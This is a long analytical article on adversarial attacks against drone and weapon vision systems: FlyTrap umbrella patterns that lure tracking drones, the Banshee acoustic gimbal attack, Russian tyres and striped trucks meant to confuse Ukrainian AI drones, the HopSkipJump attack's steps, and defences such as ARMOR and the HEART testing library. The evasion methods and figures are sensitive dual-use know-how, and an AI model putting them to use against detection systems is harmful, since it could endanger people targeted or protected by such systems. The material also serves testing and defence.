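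PercepGuard predicts what kind of object is being tracked from how its box changes over the last ten frames. In this test, it raised an alarm if it predicted anything but a pedestrian, which happened in 60.7% of the original attacks. The redesigned patterns gave the false box the proportions of a person, and the alarm rate fell to 2.8%, compared with 0.7% when there was no attack.

VOGUES also runs a separate person detector and a model that estimates body pose. It raises an alarm if the boxes from the detector and the tracker overlap too little, or if the pose does not change the way a human body's would.

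| What the camera sees | VOGUES alarm rate |
|---|---|
| A person without an umbrella | 3.7% |
| A person with an ordinary umbrella | 66.3% |
| FlyTrap, original | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap, redesigned | 52.4% |

Xie and colleagues argue that a useful defence has to tolerate ordinary umbrellas, and that FlyTrap passes because it causes fewer alarms than those umbrellas do. This is a fair objection to using VOGUES on consumer drones, but it is less convincing for a police drone, whose operator might accept a pause every time a suspect opens an umbrella. The redesigned pattern still set off more than half of the possible alarms.

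The third defence, VisionGuard, checks whether the drone's current movements are consistent with its recent ones. FlyTrap raised no alarm at any setting, even those at which normal tracking did. The box shrinks gradually, as it would if the person were walking away, so the drone responds smoothly. However, the test compared only one attack with one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long, in a simulator where the drone and the person moved along a single line.

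The redesigned patterns were only slightly less effective. The attack's success rate against MixFormer fell from 78.7% to 76.8% with the PercepGuard constraint and to 69.4% with the one for VOGUES. But to make these patterns, the attacker has to know which checks the drone runs and have similar models to design against. Xie and colleagues did not test the patterns on a commercial drone.

Other defences seem less ready. Xie and colleagues say that adversarial training, which helps classifiers, has no established version for trackers. Cleaning each image before tracking would be too slow for a drone in flight.

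DroneXL suggests comparing the camera's results with data from other sensors and flagging implausible movements. Speed alone might not be enough to identify these, because the Mini 4 Pro's approach at 5 metres per second would have been a correct response to somebody running away.

The camera's downward angle could be more informative. On flat ground, a drone 5 metres up sees a person's feet 27 degrees below the horizontal from 10 metres away, and 51 degrees below from 4 metres. An umbrella can shrink the box but cannot change the drone's height or the position of the ground, so a drone that measures its height could detect that the angle and the box imply different distances. Xie and colleagues did not test this check, which would be less accurate on a slope or when the umbrella hides the person's feet.

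### Whether bystanders notice

Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States to find out whether the umbrella would attract attention. The participants first watched a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a dry day. Of the 200, 58% did not notice the umbrella, 32.5% noticed it but would pay it little attention, and 9.5% would pay it special attention. About 79% saw nothing abnormal about using an umbrella when it isn't raining.

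The participants then compared the FlyTrap umbrella with eight umbrellas from shops. It tied for third most eye-catching, and only ten people (5%) chose it as the most suspicious.

The FlyTrap pattern did not stand out from the shop umbrellas as especially suspicious. It was named by 5% of people, whereas random picks among the nine umbrellas and "none of them" would have given each answer 10%. Xie and colleagues infer that the other 95% did not find it suspicious, but this does not follow, because the question asked for the most suspicious umbrella. Someone who distrusted two of them could name only the worse one.

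The survey also covered an easier situation than the attack, because a person who crouches behind an umbrella and keeps it pointed at a drone would probably attract more attention than someone walking in a crowd. The drone's operator might notice too, since the box visibly shrinks on the controller.

### Escaping the police or stopping a stalker

The researchers describe two opposite uses. A person being followed by a police or border guard drone could bring it down and escape. A stalking victim could do the same to a stalker's drone, and might then identify the pilot from it. Alfred Chen, one of the paper's authors, called the discovery "a double-edged sword" in an interview for *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (Magill, 2026).

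The published flights are more relevant to a stalker's consumer drone than to a police drone. Consumer drones usually follow people from within about 20 metres, the range the researchers designed the patterns for. The victim would still need to have the umbrella at hand and let the drone, with its spinning blades, come closer.

Some police drones work from much farther away. Xie and colleagues cite a model with a zoom lens that makes a number plate legible from about 250 metres. A zoom lens would also make the umbrella's pattern easier for the tracker to detect, but *s* would have to fall to 9/250, or 0.036, to pull that drone into net range. With *s* at 0.25, it would stop about 62 metres away.

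Xie and colleagues told DJI and HoverAir about the problem before publishing. DJI confirmed to Military.com in March 2026 that it had received the findings, but declined to comment on the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes". That reason does not apply to the stalking case, which involves no military use. Military.com reports no reply from HoverAir.

In June 2026, DJI published an outside security assessment that found no critical, high or medium risks. The assessment covered the software, hardware and radio links of two other drone models, so it does not show whether FlyTrap still works on the Mini 4 Pro or the Neo.

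### Moving the camera with sound

Other attacks make the drone follow something else. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which a second drone carried a large printed patch and moved with the victim drone. The victim drone stopped tracking a person and followed the patch.

In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar switch using sound instead of a printed pattern. Many camera drones hold the camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to cancel out the aircraft's movements. Sound at the right frequency makes the gyroscope vibrate and register a false rotation. The gimbal swings the camera to compensate, which abruptly shifts the tracked person to another part of the picture, and the tracker may lock on to someone nearby.

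In ten trials against a commercial drone hovering at about 5 metres, Banshee made the drone's own tracker lost or switch its target eight times, including six switches to the other person. Li and colleagues report a 95.5% success rate across all their physical trials, but every trial except these ten took place on a bench. In flight, they produced the vibration with a small device attached to the gimbal. They tested sound through the air only on the bench, with a speaker about 10 centimetres from the gimbal.

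Banshee requires less knowledge of the tracker than FlyTrap's strongest patterns do, but much more equipment. The attacker needs a gimbal identical to the drone's to learn how it responds to sound, and must monitor the positions of the drone and both people during the attack. The attacker also runs a substitute tracker to plan the camera's movements.

Substitutes that match a target's appearance worked better against the commercial drone than those that predict the target's motion. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the drone's own tracker uses appearance. They inferred this from the drone's behaviour alone, but they controlled the experiment and could repeat it. They learned only the general type of tracker, not its parameters.

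### Following a person and selecting a target

In the FlyTrap trials, a user had already selected the person to follow, and the tracker didn't have to recognise what it was following. The results therefore don't show whether an umbrella could stop a detector from recognising a person.

The attack also depended on timing. The user drew the box around a person without an open umbrella, and the attack exploited the change when the umbrella opened. A painted truck's pattern is already in the template when the tracker locks on, so there is no such change to exploit.

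An attack drone in its final approach also flies at its target instead of keeping a distance from it. A small box in the middle of an umbrella would keep the drone aimed at the person holding the umbrella. A pattern would have to move the box away from the target to make the drone miss, but Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the box stayed on the umbrella.

A reconnaissance drone that follows a vehicle from a fixed distance is a closer match. If it judges that distance by the size of the box it draws around the vehicle, a pattern on the vehicle might draw it into range of a net or a gun. A drone with a rangefinder, like the one Ukrainian intelligence found in the V2U, could detect that the box was wrong.

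## Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks in Ukraine

The FlyTrap umbrella was designed by computation on a known tracker. Russian forces have tried two cheaper measures, apparently without using a model: laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers and painting black-and-white stripes on supply trucks. Both seem to rest on a general guess that software trained on pictures of ordinary aircraft and trucks will fail to recognise ones that look odd. The guess is reasonable, but no published account shows that either measure has saved an aircraft or a truck.

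### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023, satellite images showed coverings on Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 480 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Sharper images showed that the coverings were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on top.

Observers had to infer why Russia put tyres on its aircraft. Fighterbomber, a Russian channel, posted a picture of a tyre-covered Su-34 strike aircraft without explaining the tyres, according to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*. Cotovio and Mezzofiore could not verify the purpose in CNN's *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, but experts told them that the tyres might add a layer of protection against drones and make the aircraft less visible. Ukrinform's *Russia covering aircraft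 with car tires will unlikely protect them from drones* reports that a NATO official thought they were a defence against drones.

The War Zone thought it most likely that the Russians wanted to confuse missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with a stored picture. Its main evidence was that no tyres had appeared after earlier attacks on Engels-2 by crude drones, but they did appear just after Ukraine first fired a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, on 23 August. The Neptune's claimed range was about 400 kilometres, too short to reach the base without modifications, so if this explanation is right, the Russians were preparing for a future threat.

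Tyres later appeared at bases where the Neptune explanation fits less well. By October 2024, a Tu-95MS at Olenya, some 1,800 kilometres from Ukraine, had about 25 tyres on each wing, according to The Barents Observer's *Olenya airbase covers up amid drone fears*. Drones had attacked the base at least three times in the preceding months.

In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said during a panel discussion that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. Moore called this a "classic unclassified example" and used it to show that soldiers need to be able to retrain models quickly. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats the remark as official confirmation of Russia's motive. The transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced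 Technologies in the Fight*, supports less than that, because Moore did not mention Russia or missiles in the passage and gave no test results.

Other outlets read even more into Moore's remark. Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* attributes to him a claim about what the Russians believed the tyres would do. Moore's words are reasonable evidence that tyres can disturb recognition software, but weak evidence of why Russian crews put them on their aircraft.

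### Stripes on trucks

Photographs of striped Russian trucks began circulating in late May 2026. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, cites a 30 May report about a KamAZ truck with black-and-white geometric stripes. By 1 June, pictures showed both KamAZ and Ural trucks. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, distinguished two designs, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of each truck, including the wheels.

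This time, people on the Russian side stated a purpose. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, quotes a military blogger's caption, "An attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", and reports that a blogger mentioned the Hornet drone specifically. The Russian outlet www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) gives the same purpose and adds that nobody had yet reported how well the paint worked. These bloggers and journalists may not have spoken to the people who painted the trucks. One of the bloggers thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms.

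The painters probably had no copy of the Hornet's model. In May, Russian forces reportedly had a captured Hornet's hardware but not its software. Two very different designs also appeared at the same time, which looks more like trial and error than computation, though photographs alone are not enough to confirm this.

Many reports call the stripes "dazzle camouflage", after the patterns that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Those patterns made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's speed and heading, which they needed to aim a torpedo at where the ship would be. A drone diving at a truck can keep correcting its course, so it depends much less on such estimates. If stripes protect a truck, they must do so mainly by preventing the software from recognising it.

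### Matching against a stored picture

The tyres and the stripes may have been meant to defeat two different kinds of software. A missile that uses image matching carries a picture of its target or the surrounding scene. A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that the Neptune flies to a set location by GPS, then uses an infrared camera to look for a target that matches a pre-loaded image. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match.

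One common way to measure a match is normalised correlation:

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²),

where *a*ᵢ is the brightness of each point in the stored picture, *b*ᵢ is the brightness of the same point in the camera's image, and *ā* and *b̄* are the averages. A perfect match gives 1. The Neptune may use a different formula, but a small example shows the principle. Take six points in a line across a wing, with the bright wing in the middle and the darker ground on both sides.

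| Image | Brightness at the six points | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Stored picture | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Everything half as bright | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Tyres over half the wing | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.63 |

Dimming the whole scene does not affect the match because the pattern stays the same. Tyres that look as dark as the ground do change the pattern, so a missile that requires an *r* of 0.7 would reject the aircraft.

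Tyres have less effect if the stored picture shows more of the surroundings. Suppose it also includes a building as wide and bright as the wing, with the same amount of dark ground around it. The tyres then lower *r* only to 0.82, and the missile accepts the match. The attacker can also load a newer picture that shows the tyres, and loading it requires no training. The ground crew would then have to rearrange the tyres.

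### Recognition by a trained network

A trained detector responds to features that many of its training images share, rather than comparing the camera's image with one stored picture. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that such an algorithm learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. Stripes change all four features. They add strong edges where a plain truck has none, and they can obscure the real edges of the cab, windows and wheels.

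Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution". The detector may then miss or mislabel a truck, but it may also recognise it correctly. He says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that an AI "may not realize" what a striped truck is.

This uncertainty is the main difference between an unfamiliar pattern and one computed against a particular model. The four-pixel truck detector from earlier has weights of +2, −1, +3 and −2, and reports a truck when the score exceeds 1.5. The plain truck scores 1.9. Painting the four pixels white, black, white and black gives

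2 × 1 − 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 5,

while the same stripes shifted by one pixel give

2 × 0 − 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −3.

The two coats of paint would look almost identical to a person, but the first makes the truck much easier to detect and the second hides it. Without the model, a painter has to guess which one to use. Such extreme results are less likely in a real network, with thousands of pixels and many viewing angles, but the painter still can't know in advance whether a pattern will help.

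In Suryanto and colleagues' simulated comparison, even a random pattern made a car harder to detect, though much less so than the computed one. The comparison did not include zebra stripes or trucks.

### Tyre-covered aircraft in the June 2025 attack

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from containers trucked close to several Russian airfields. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared video of the attack with satellite images and concluded that the drones destroyed 12 aircraft (seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport), damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* gives the same likely losses, although Ukraine initially claimed to have attacked 41 targets.

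Tyres did not stop the drones from reaching aircraft. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that drones targeted an An-12 with tyres on its wings, apparently the one that Janes lists as destroyed. It also describes clips of drones landing on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance aircraft, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags. Janes lists both A-50s as only possibly damaged.

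These strikes provide little evidence about recognition software because, according to Janes, human pilots probably took manual control near the targets. A pilot can recognise a bomber under a layer of tyres. But the SBU said that some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". The newsletter Trench Art also says the drones reportedly had AI seekers trained to recognise Russian bomber types.

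Judging whether the tyres worked would require the success rates of software-guided drones against covered and uncovered aircraft, but the published loss counts do not separate these drones from the piloted ones. Even a high success rate against covered aircraft might show only that the SBU had prepared for the tyres. Pictures of tyre-covered bombers had been public for almost two years, so developers could have included them in the training data.

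### What is known about striped trucks

There is even less evidence on stripes. On 3 June 2026, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the paint "will not prevent us in any way from burning this equipment". UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes him but describes no strike on a striped truck and gives no numbers. Kolesnyk also has a reason to persuade the Russians that their camouflage doesn't work.

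A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces are continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine is continuously adapting, but he declined to give details. His statement suggests that Ukrainian developers have taken the problem seriously, which would be sensible whether or not the first stripes had worked.

Even if there were plenty of strike footage, it would be hard to tell from it how often stripes work, because people seldom publish video from a drone that flies past a truck without detecting it. A video of a burning striped truck would show only that stripes do not always work.

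A proper comparison would need many trucks. Suppose drones hit one in ten plain trucks and stripes halve that rate. An analyst would then need records of about 435 striped trucks and 435 plain ones on similar journeys to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest controlled test, which does not involve stripes. A detector trained on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles had a mean average precision of 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of real camouflaged ones. It scored 54.1 on vehicles covered in foliage and 60.4 on those under nets.

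Multispectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves the vehicle's shape largely intact, had less effect, with a result of 75.4. Paint also leaves the shape intact, so this result is probably the best available guide to the effect of stripes. The comparison is rough, though, because the multispectral photographs covered only four kinds of vehicle and the figure for plain vehicles covers seven.

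The test differs from a drone's task in two other ways. The vehicles were easy to see in most of the photographs, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart. A drone hunting trucks doesn't need to tell a KamAZ from a Ural, so some of the detector's errors would not protect a truck. On the other hand, most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground. A truck seen from several hundred metres up covers far fewer pixels, so the detector has less of its shape to rely on.

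### People and thermal cameras

The simplest objection to the stripes is that people notice them. Newdick writes that the paint is far more conspicuous than ordinary green, so it is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. Brave1's spokesman says that a human always authorises a strike. The Radionavigation Laboratory wrote in July 2026 that remote operators still flew the drones on the battlefield.

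RFE/RL describes a reported "choose-and-forget" sequence for the Hornet, in which the operator selects an object that the software may have flagged and the drone then dives on its own. This could let one operator oversee several drones. If the operator checks only what the software has flagged, conspicuous paint matters less, so the stripes would be most useful during the search, as Newdick also suggests.

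Thermal cameras are a more serious problem for the stripes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence think tank, said in the same article that the stripes' effect also depends on whether the Russians add thermal camouflage or use paint that itself reduces the truck's heat signature.

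Khomenko reports a stronger claim, that paint would not affect thermal sensors at all. This is overstated for sunny days, when the dark stripes would be warmer than the white ones, but at night a running engine would still stand out despite the paint.

### Repainting and retraining

Ukrainian developers can also retrain their models on pictures of striped trucks. Humphreys told RFE/RL that this would require thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the pattern "and the cycle starts again". A different design, with black-and-white swirls, was in use within days of the first photographs.

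Moore had described the same problem with tyres two years earlier, saying that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and the model fails again. At the same event, the moderator, Allen, cited a colleague's view that a model is of little use in Ukraine unless it changes every week, because Russian tactics change that often.

The advantage depends on which side works faster. Suppose the Russians change their pattern every eight weeks and each new pattern defeats the current model completely. The trucks are always protected if Ukrainian developers need six months to respond, but only a quarter of the time if they need two weeks. The Russians also have to repaint every truck by hand, whereas a developer can copy a new model to any number of drones before launch.

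An experiment by Stein and colleagues suggests that retraining may need fewer real photographs than Humphreys expects. They used AI image editors to add camouflage to their photographs of plain vehicles, then trained the detector on a mixture of edited and original pictures. In another version, they drew evenly spaced black bars across the originals. The table shows the detector's mean average precision on real photographs.

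| Added to the training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Camouflage from the best general-purpose editor | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Camouflage from the same editor, tuned on real examples | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

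The general-purpose editor restored 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to camouflage, with no loss on plain vehicles. It did not help with multispectral camouflage, which it could not imitate convincingly. Stein and colleagues then tuned the editor on 14 examples of it, and the score rose from 70.9 to 76.5. When the synthetic share of the training images was raised from a quarter to half, the score reached 79.8, but the detector did worse on camouflage overall. These differences are uncertain because results varied considerably between repeated runs.

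Fourteen pictures are not many, and the photographs of striped trucks on Telegram may already have given Ukrainian developers enough examples to start with. Stripes are also probably easier to imitate with an image editor than a specialised military fabric.

The black bars look nothing like real camouflage, but they raised the overall result by 5.8 points because the detector had to learn to recognise partly hidden vehicles. A developer might similarly train a model on trucks with hundreds of random paint schemes before the Russians use any of them, so that each new pattern would be less unfamiliar. Newdick cautions that nobody knows how hard it would be to prepare a model for an endless variety of patterns.

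### A model that looks for stripes

Newdick raises a worse possibility for the Russians, that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so the paint would identify it as hostile and make it easier to find than a plain green one.

Marijan warned in the France 24 article that a model trained too aggressively on a pattern might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. This is a real danger because civilian and military vehicles share the roads where Hornets look for targets. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 50 are striped trucks. A model that flags 98% of the striped trucks and 1% of the other vehicles would flag 49 trucks and about 10 other vehicles, so roughly one alert in six would be wrong.

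Discussing recognition in general, De Cubber says that developers of a model that targets military buses don't want it to generalise to school buses. A narrowly trained model is safer for civilians but more likely to miss a military vehicle with unusual paint.

### Decoys

Russia has also tried to make software or analysts see aircraft where there are none. Crews have painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the ground at air bases, some complete with tyres. According to The War Zone, fairly sharp commercial satellite images are enough to tell the paintings from real aircraft. A missile that compares a rough outline with a stored picture might be worse at telling them apart, though no published test shows this.

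The defence ministry claims in Konyk's report that Ukraine's drones tell decoys from real equipment by shape, surface and engine heat. If so, stripes would directly interfere only with the surface comparison, although they may also blur the vehicle's outline. Engine heat is a useful clue for trucks on a road but less useful for parked equipment, because a real bomber that has been standing for hours has cold engines too. A drone that rejected every cold target would ignore many real ones.

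Decoys have a record of success against air defences. Édouard Maurin, who worked in a command post at Pokrovsk in 2025, describes Russian drones with lenses that make them look like armed Shahed drones on radar. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. But these decoys imitate a radar signature, so their success does not show that a painted or wooden vehicle would fool a neural network.

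Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should try to deceive automated systems as well as enemy commanders. The article's first-hand evidence is about deceiving people. Maurin drew two Russian soldiers out of a bunker with a fake radio call. Maurin admits that the effect on automated classifiers "is my proposal, not an observed result", an admission made more credible by the fact that Maurin founded a company that develops decoys. Maurin expects any advantage to be greatest when the enemy first encounters a decoy, since a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as a fake.

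## HEART: testing drone image models before an attacker does

Stein and colleagues trained their detector on imitation camouflage, which a developer can do before the enemy paints any trucks. A developer can also attack the model to find out how it fails while there is still time to change it. HEART, an open-source library made for the US Defense Department, supplies ready-made attacks for such tests.

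### The library and its example

IBM created HEART, short for Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, with a Defense Department programme called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* lists drones and surveillance among HEART's intended uses. MITRE describes JATIC as a suite of compatible tools for testing AI models, funded by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A video by Payne (2025) shows how an engineer would use the tools on image models from vendors and the government.

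IBM hosts HEART's code. According to HEART's introduction, the attacks come from a larger toolbox that the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm maintains. HEART measures a model's accuracy on ordinary images, its accuracy on attacked images and the average size of the changes the attacks make.

HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks* demonstrates two attacks using ten images and a small network that assigns one of six labels, such as "building" or "engineering vehicle". The images come from xView, the satellite dataset RAND used to train one of its detectors, although the guide calls them drone imagery.

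The first attack, HopSkipJump, uses only the model's labels. It found no starting point for eight of the ten images and returned them unchanged. This is weak evidence that the model is robust, because the settings allowed only one attempt per image.

The second attack draws a coloured laser beam across each image. The model then labelled five of the ten images correctly, down from eight. With so few images, the attack's true success rate on images the model normally labels correctly could be from about 9% to 76%. The beam was also added digitally rather than shone on a real object. HEART gives no query counts for either attack, so the example shows testers how to use the tools but doesn't show how many queries an outsider would need to do the same.

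HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, a longer lesson, is closer to a drone's task. Users attack an object detector with techniques such as adversarial patches to find its weaknesses, then try to defend it with methods such as JPEG compression.

### How HopSkipJump works

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright designed HopSkipJump for an attacker who can query a classifier but sees only its final label. In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), they describe a loop with four steps:

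1. The attacker mixes random noise into the original image until the model gives a wrong label.
2. The attacker moves this image back towards the original, repeatedly halving the search interval, and stops just before the correct label returns. The image now lies at the decision boundary.
3. The attacker queries many slightly altered copies of the boundary image. Some get the original label and others a wrong one, which reveals roughly which way the boundary faces.
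4. The attacker steps away from the boundary, further into the region of wrong labels, and goes back to step 2.

The estimate in step 3 is

*g* = (1/*B*) Σ *φ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ,

where *B* is the number of copies, *u*ᵢ is the random direction in which the attacker changed copy *i*, and *φ*ᵢ is +1 if the copy got a wrong label and −1 if it got the original one. Directions that tend to produce wrong labels add up, and the rest mostly cancel.

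With the four-pixel truck detector, one round can bring the attacker close to the smallest change that removes the label "truck". The original image scores 1.9, and the label disappears at 1.5. The attacker starts from a black image, which scores 0, and moves back towards the original until the label returns, when every pixel has 79% of its original brightness. The total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is then 0.181. If the attacker estimates the direction perfectly, one step and another search reduce this to 0.108. The smallest change that removes the label is 0.4/√18 ≈ 0.094.

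Real images take far more queries. The next table shows Chen and colleagues' median results for colour photographs, converted to the average change in each colour value, out of 255 brightness steps. The photographs were 224 pixels square, the same size as the images in HEART's guide.

| Queries per image | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 25 |
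| 20,000 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

An earlier label-only method, Boundary Attack, needed 20,000 queries to reach 1.8 steps. The table also contradicts the suggestion in HEART's guide that aiming for a chosen label can be easier. The guide's run with a chosen label allowed 100 attempts at finding a starting point instead of one, so its two runs can't be compared fairly.

Model extraction takes fewer queries than HopSkipJump when the attacker has many images to change. Papernot and colleagues used 6,400 queries to build a copy of the target model and could then design changes to 10,000 digits without querying the target again. HopSkipJump starts afresh for every image, so 10,000 images at 1,000 queries each would take 10 million queries. But it needs no substitute model and doesn't rely on an attack transferring, because the target has already labelled every result.

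HopSkipJump is useful to a model's owner because it never uses the model's gradient, so it can expose a defence that only flattens the gradient, as in one of Papernot and colleagues' digit classifiers. Chen and colleagues recommend it as a simple first test of new defences.

### Why it suits a test bench better than a drone in flight

On a bench, a tester can submit the same image twice and get the same label, and each query costs almost nothing. The tester can also make extremely small changes, which step 3 requires. In Chen and colleagues' method, the distance between the boundary image and its altered copies is the current total change divided by the number of values in the image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. At the median for 1,000 queries, a total change of 9.75, the copies differ from the boundary image by an average of

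9.75 / 150,528 / √150,528 × 255 ≈ 0.00004 brightness steps per value.

No one could paint a difference this small on a truck, and a camera that records brightness in whole steps would not register it. Even in a bench test, the software must accept fractional pixel values, because saving the altered image as an ordinary file would round the change away.

Unreliable answers cause a second difficulty. If a drone's behaviour matches its model's label 80% of the time, a search that needs ten correct answers in a row gets them only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers whose answers vary randomly, but the attacker must still control the image.

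Camouflage designers also need one pattern that works from many angles, whereas HopSkipJump alters every pixel of a single image. GRAPHITE, another method in HEART's glossary, is closer to what they need because it designs patches that people can apply as stickers and allows for changes in viewpoint and light. It can work from a model's output labels alone, but it still needs a model the designers can query, such as one running on a captured drone.

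### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training tries to remove the weaknesses that such tests find. The developer looks for parameters *θ* that achieve

min over *θ*: E[max over *δ*: *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)],

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *δ* a change within set limits and *L* the model's error. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part trains the model to handle it. If finding the change takes ten gradient steps, each training step takes about 11 times as long as usual. The developer's computers bear this cost, while the finished network runs on the drone at its normal speed.

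Developers of aerial detectors also often have only a few hundred labelled images from the place where the detector will work. Wang, Lau and colleagues (*ARMOR*, 2026) trained a YOLOv3 detector on 780 images of one street, from the same footage that Du and colleagues used for their roof patches. They tried adversarial training, but it was unstable and gave poor results in every setting. They also cite an earlier attempt to make a detector robust, which lowered its mean average precision on ordinary images by 36%.

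The paper's own method, ARMOR, avoids computing attacks during training. It first trains the detector normally. It then blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so that the detector has to rely on the cars, and pastes patches of random pixels onto the cars. Training only on these altered images caused many false detections, because the detector learned to treat any area that wasn't black as a car. A final phase therefore mixes the full images back in.

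The table gives the detector's average confidence for cars. The first patch was designed on the original detector, before any training on the street. For the second, the attacker had the parameters of the detector after that training.

| Defence | No patch | Patch designed on original detector | Patch designed on trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no training on the street | 0.83 | 0.14 | – |
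| Ordinary training on the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.14–0.30 |
| Patch masking (PAD) | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.14–0.30 |
| JPEG compression (SHIELD) | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.14–0.30 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

ARMOR is clearly the best of these, but it still misses some cars. Its scores average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they follow a bell curve, about 27% of the cars fall below the usual threshold of 0.5. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack, the most effective version lowered the average to 0.48. An attacker who knows the defence and tries several designs could therefore hide roughly half the cars.

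The second patch cut the ordinarily trained detector's confidence to 0.14, but the detector's average precision was still 0.95, compared with 0.97 for ARMOR. The patched cars still scored higher than almost everything else in the images, so a much lower threshold would have recovered most of them. The scores probably separated the cars this well because the camera was fixed and the detector had been trained on images of the same street. A drone over unfamiliar ground would produce more false detections at a low threshold.

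The researchers also tested the detectors on drone footage of a car park, where the camera moved and the background kept changing. ARMOR's confidence fell from 0.90 without a patch to 0.71 with a patch designed against it, while the confidence of the detector with ordinary training fell from 0.94 to 0.43. In a street test, they put a printed patch on a real car, which the attacker had designed without knowing about either detector. ARMOR's confidence was 0.75, and the other detector's was 0.38.

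ARMOR adds no computation on board, because the drone runs the same network as before. It also helped YOLOv11n, a detector small enough for a cheap drone at 5 megabytes, compared with 241 for YOLOv3. When the small detector had ordinary training, a patch designed on YOLOv3 lowered its confidence from 0.66 to 0.55. With ARMOR, the patch left its confidence at 0.68. Wang and colleagues did not attack the small detector with a patch designed on it, which would have been a harder test.

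ARMOR's main drawback appeared with fast-moving toy cars. Even without a patch, motion blur lowered its confidence to 0.65, while ordinary training still gave 0.95. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR depends so heavily on the cars' appearance that it performs worse when blur changes it. A drone diving at a moving truck is likely to record blurred images too.

### Finding and covering the patch

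Another approach cleans the image before it reaches the detector, which stays unchanged. PAD masks areas whose information content and compressibility differ from those of their surroundings. It gave the second-best result against the first patch, behind ARMOR, but the average confidence of 0.48 is still below the usual threshold.

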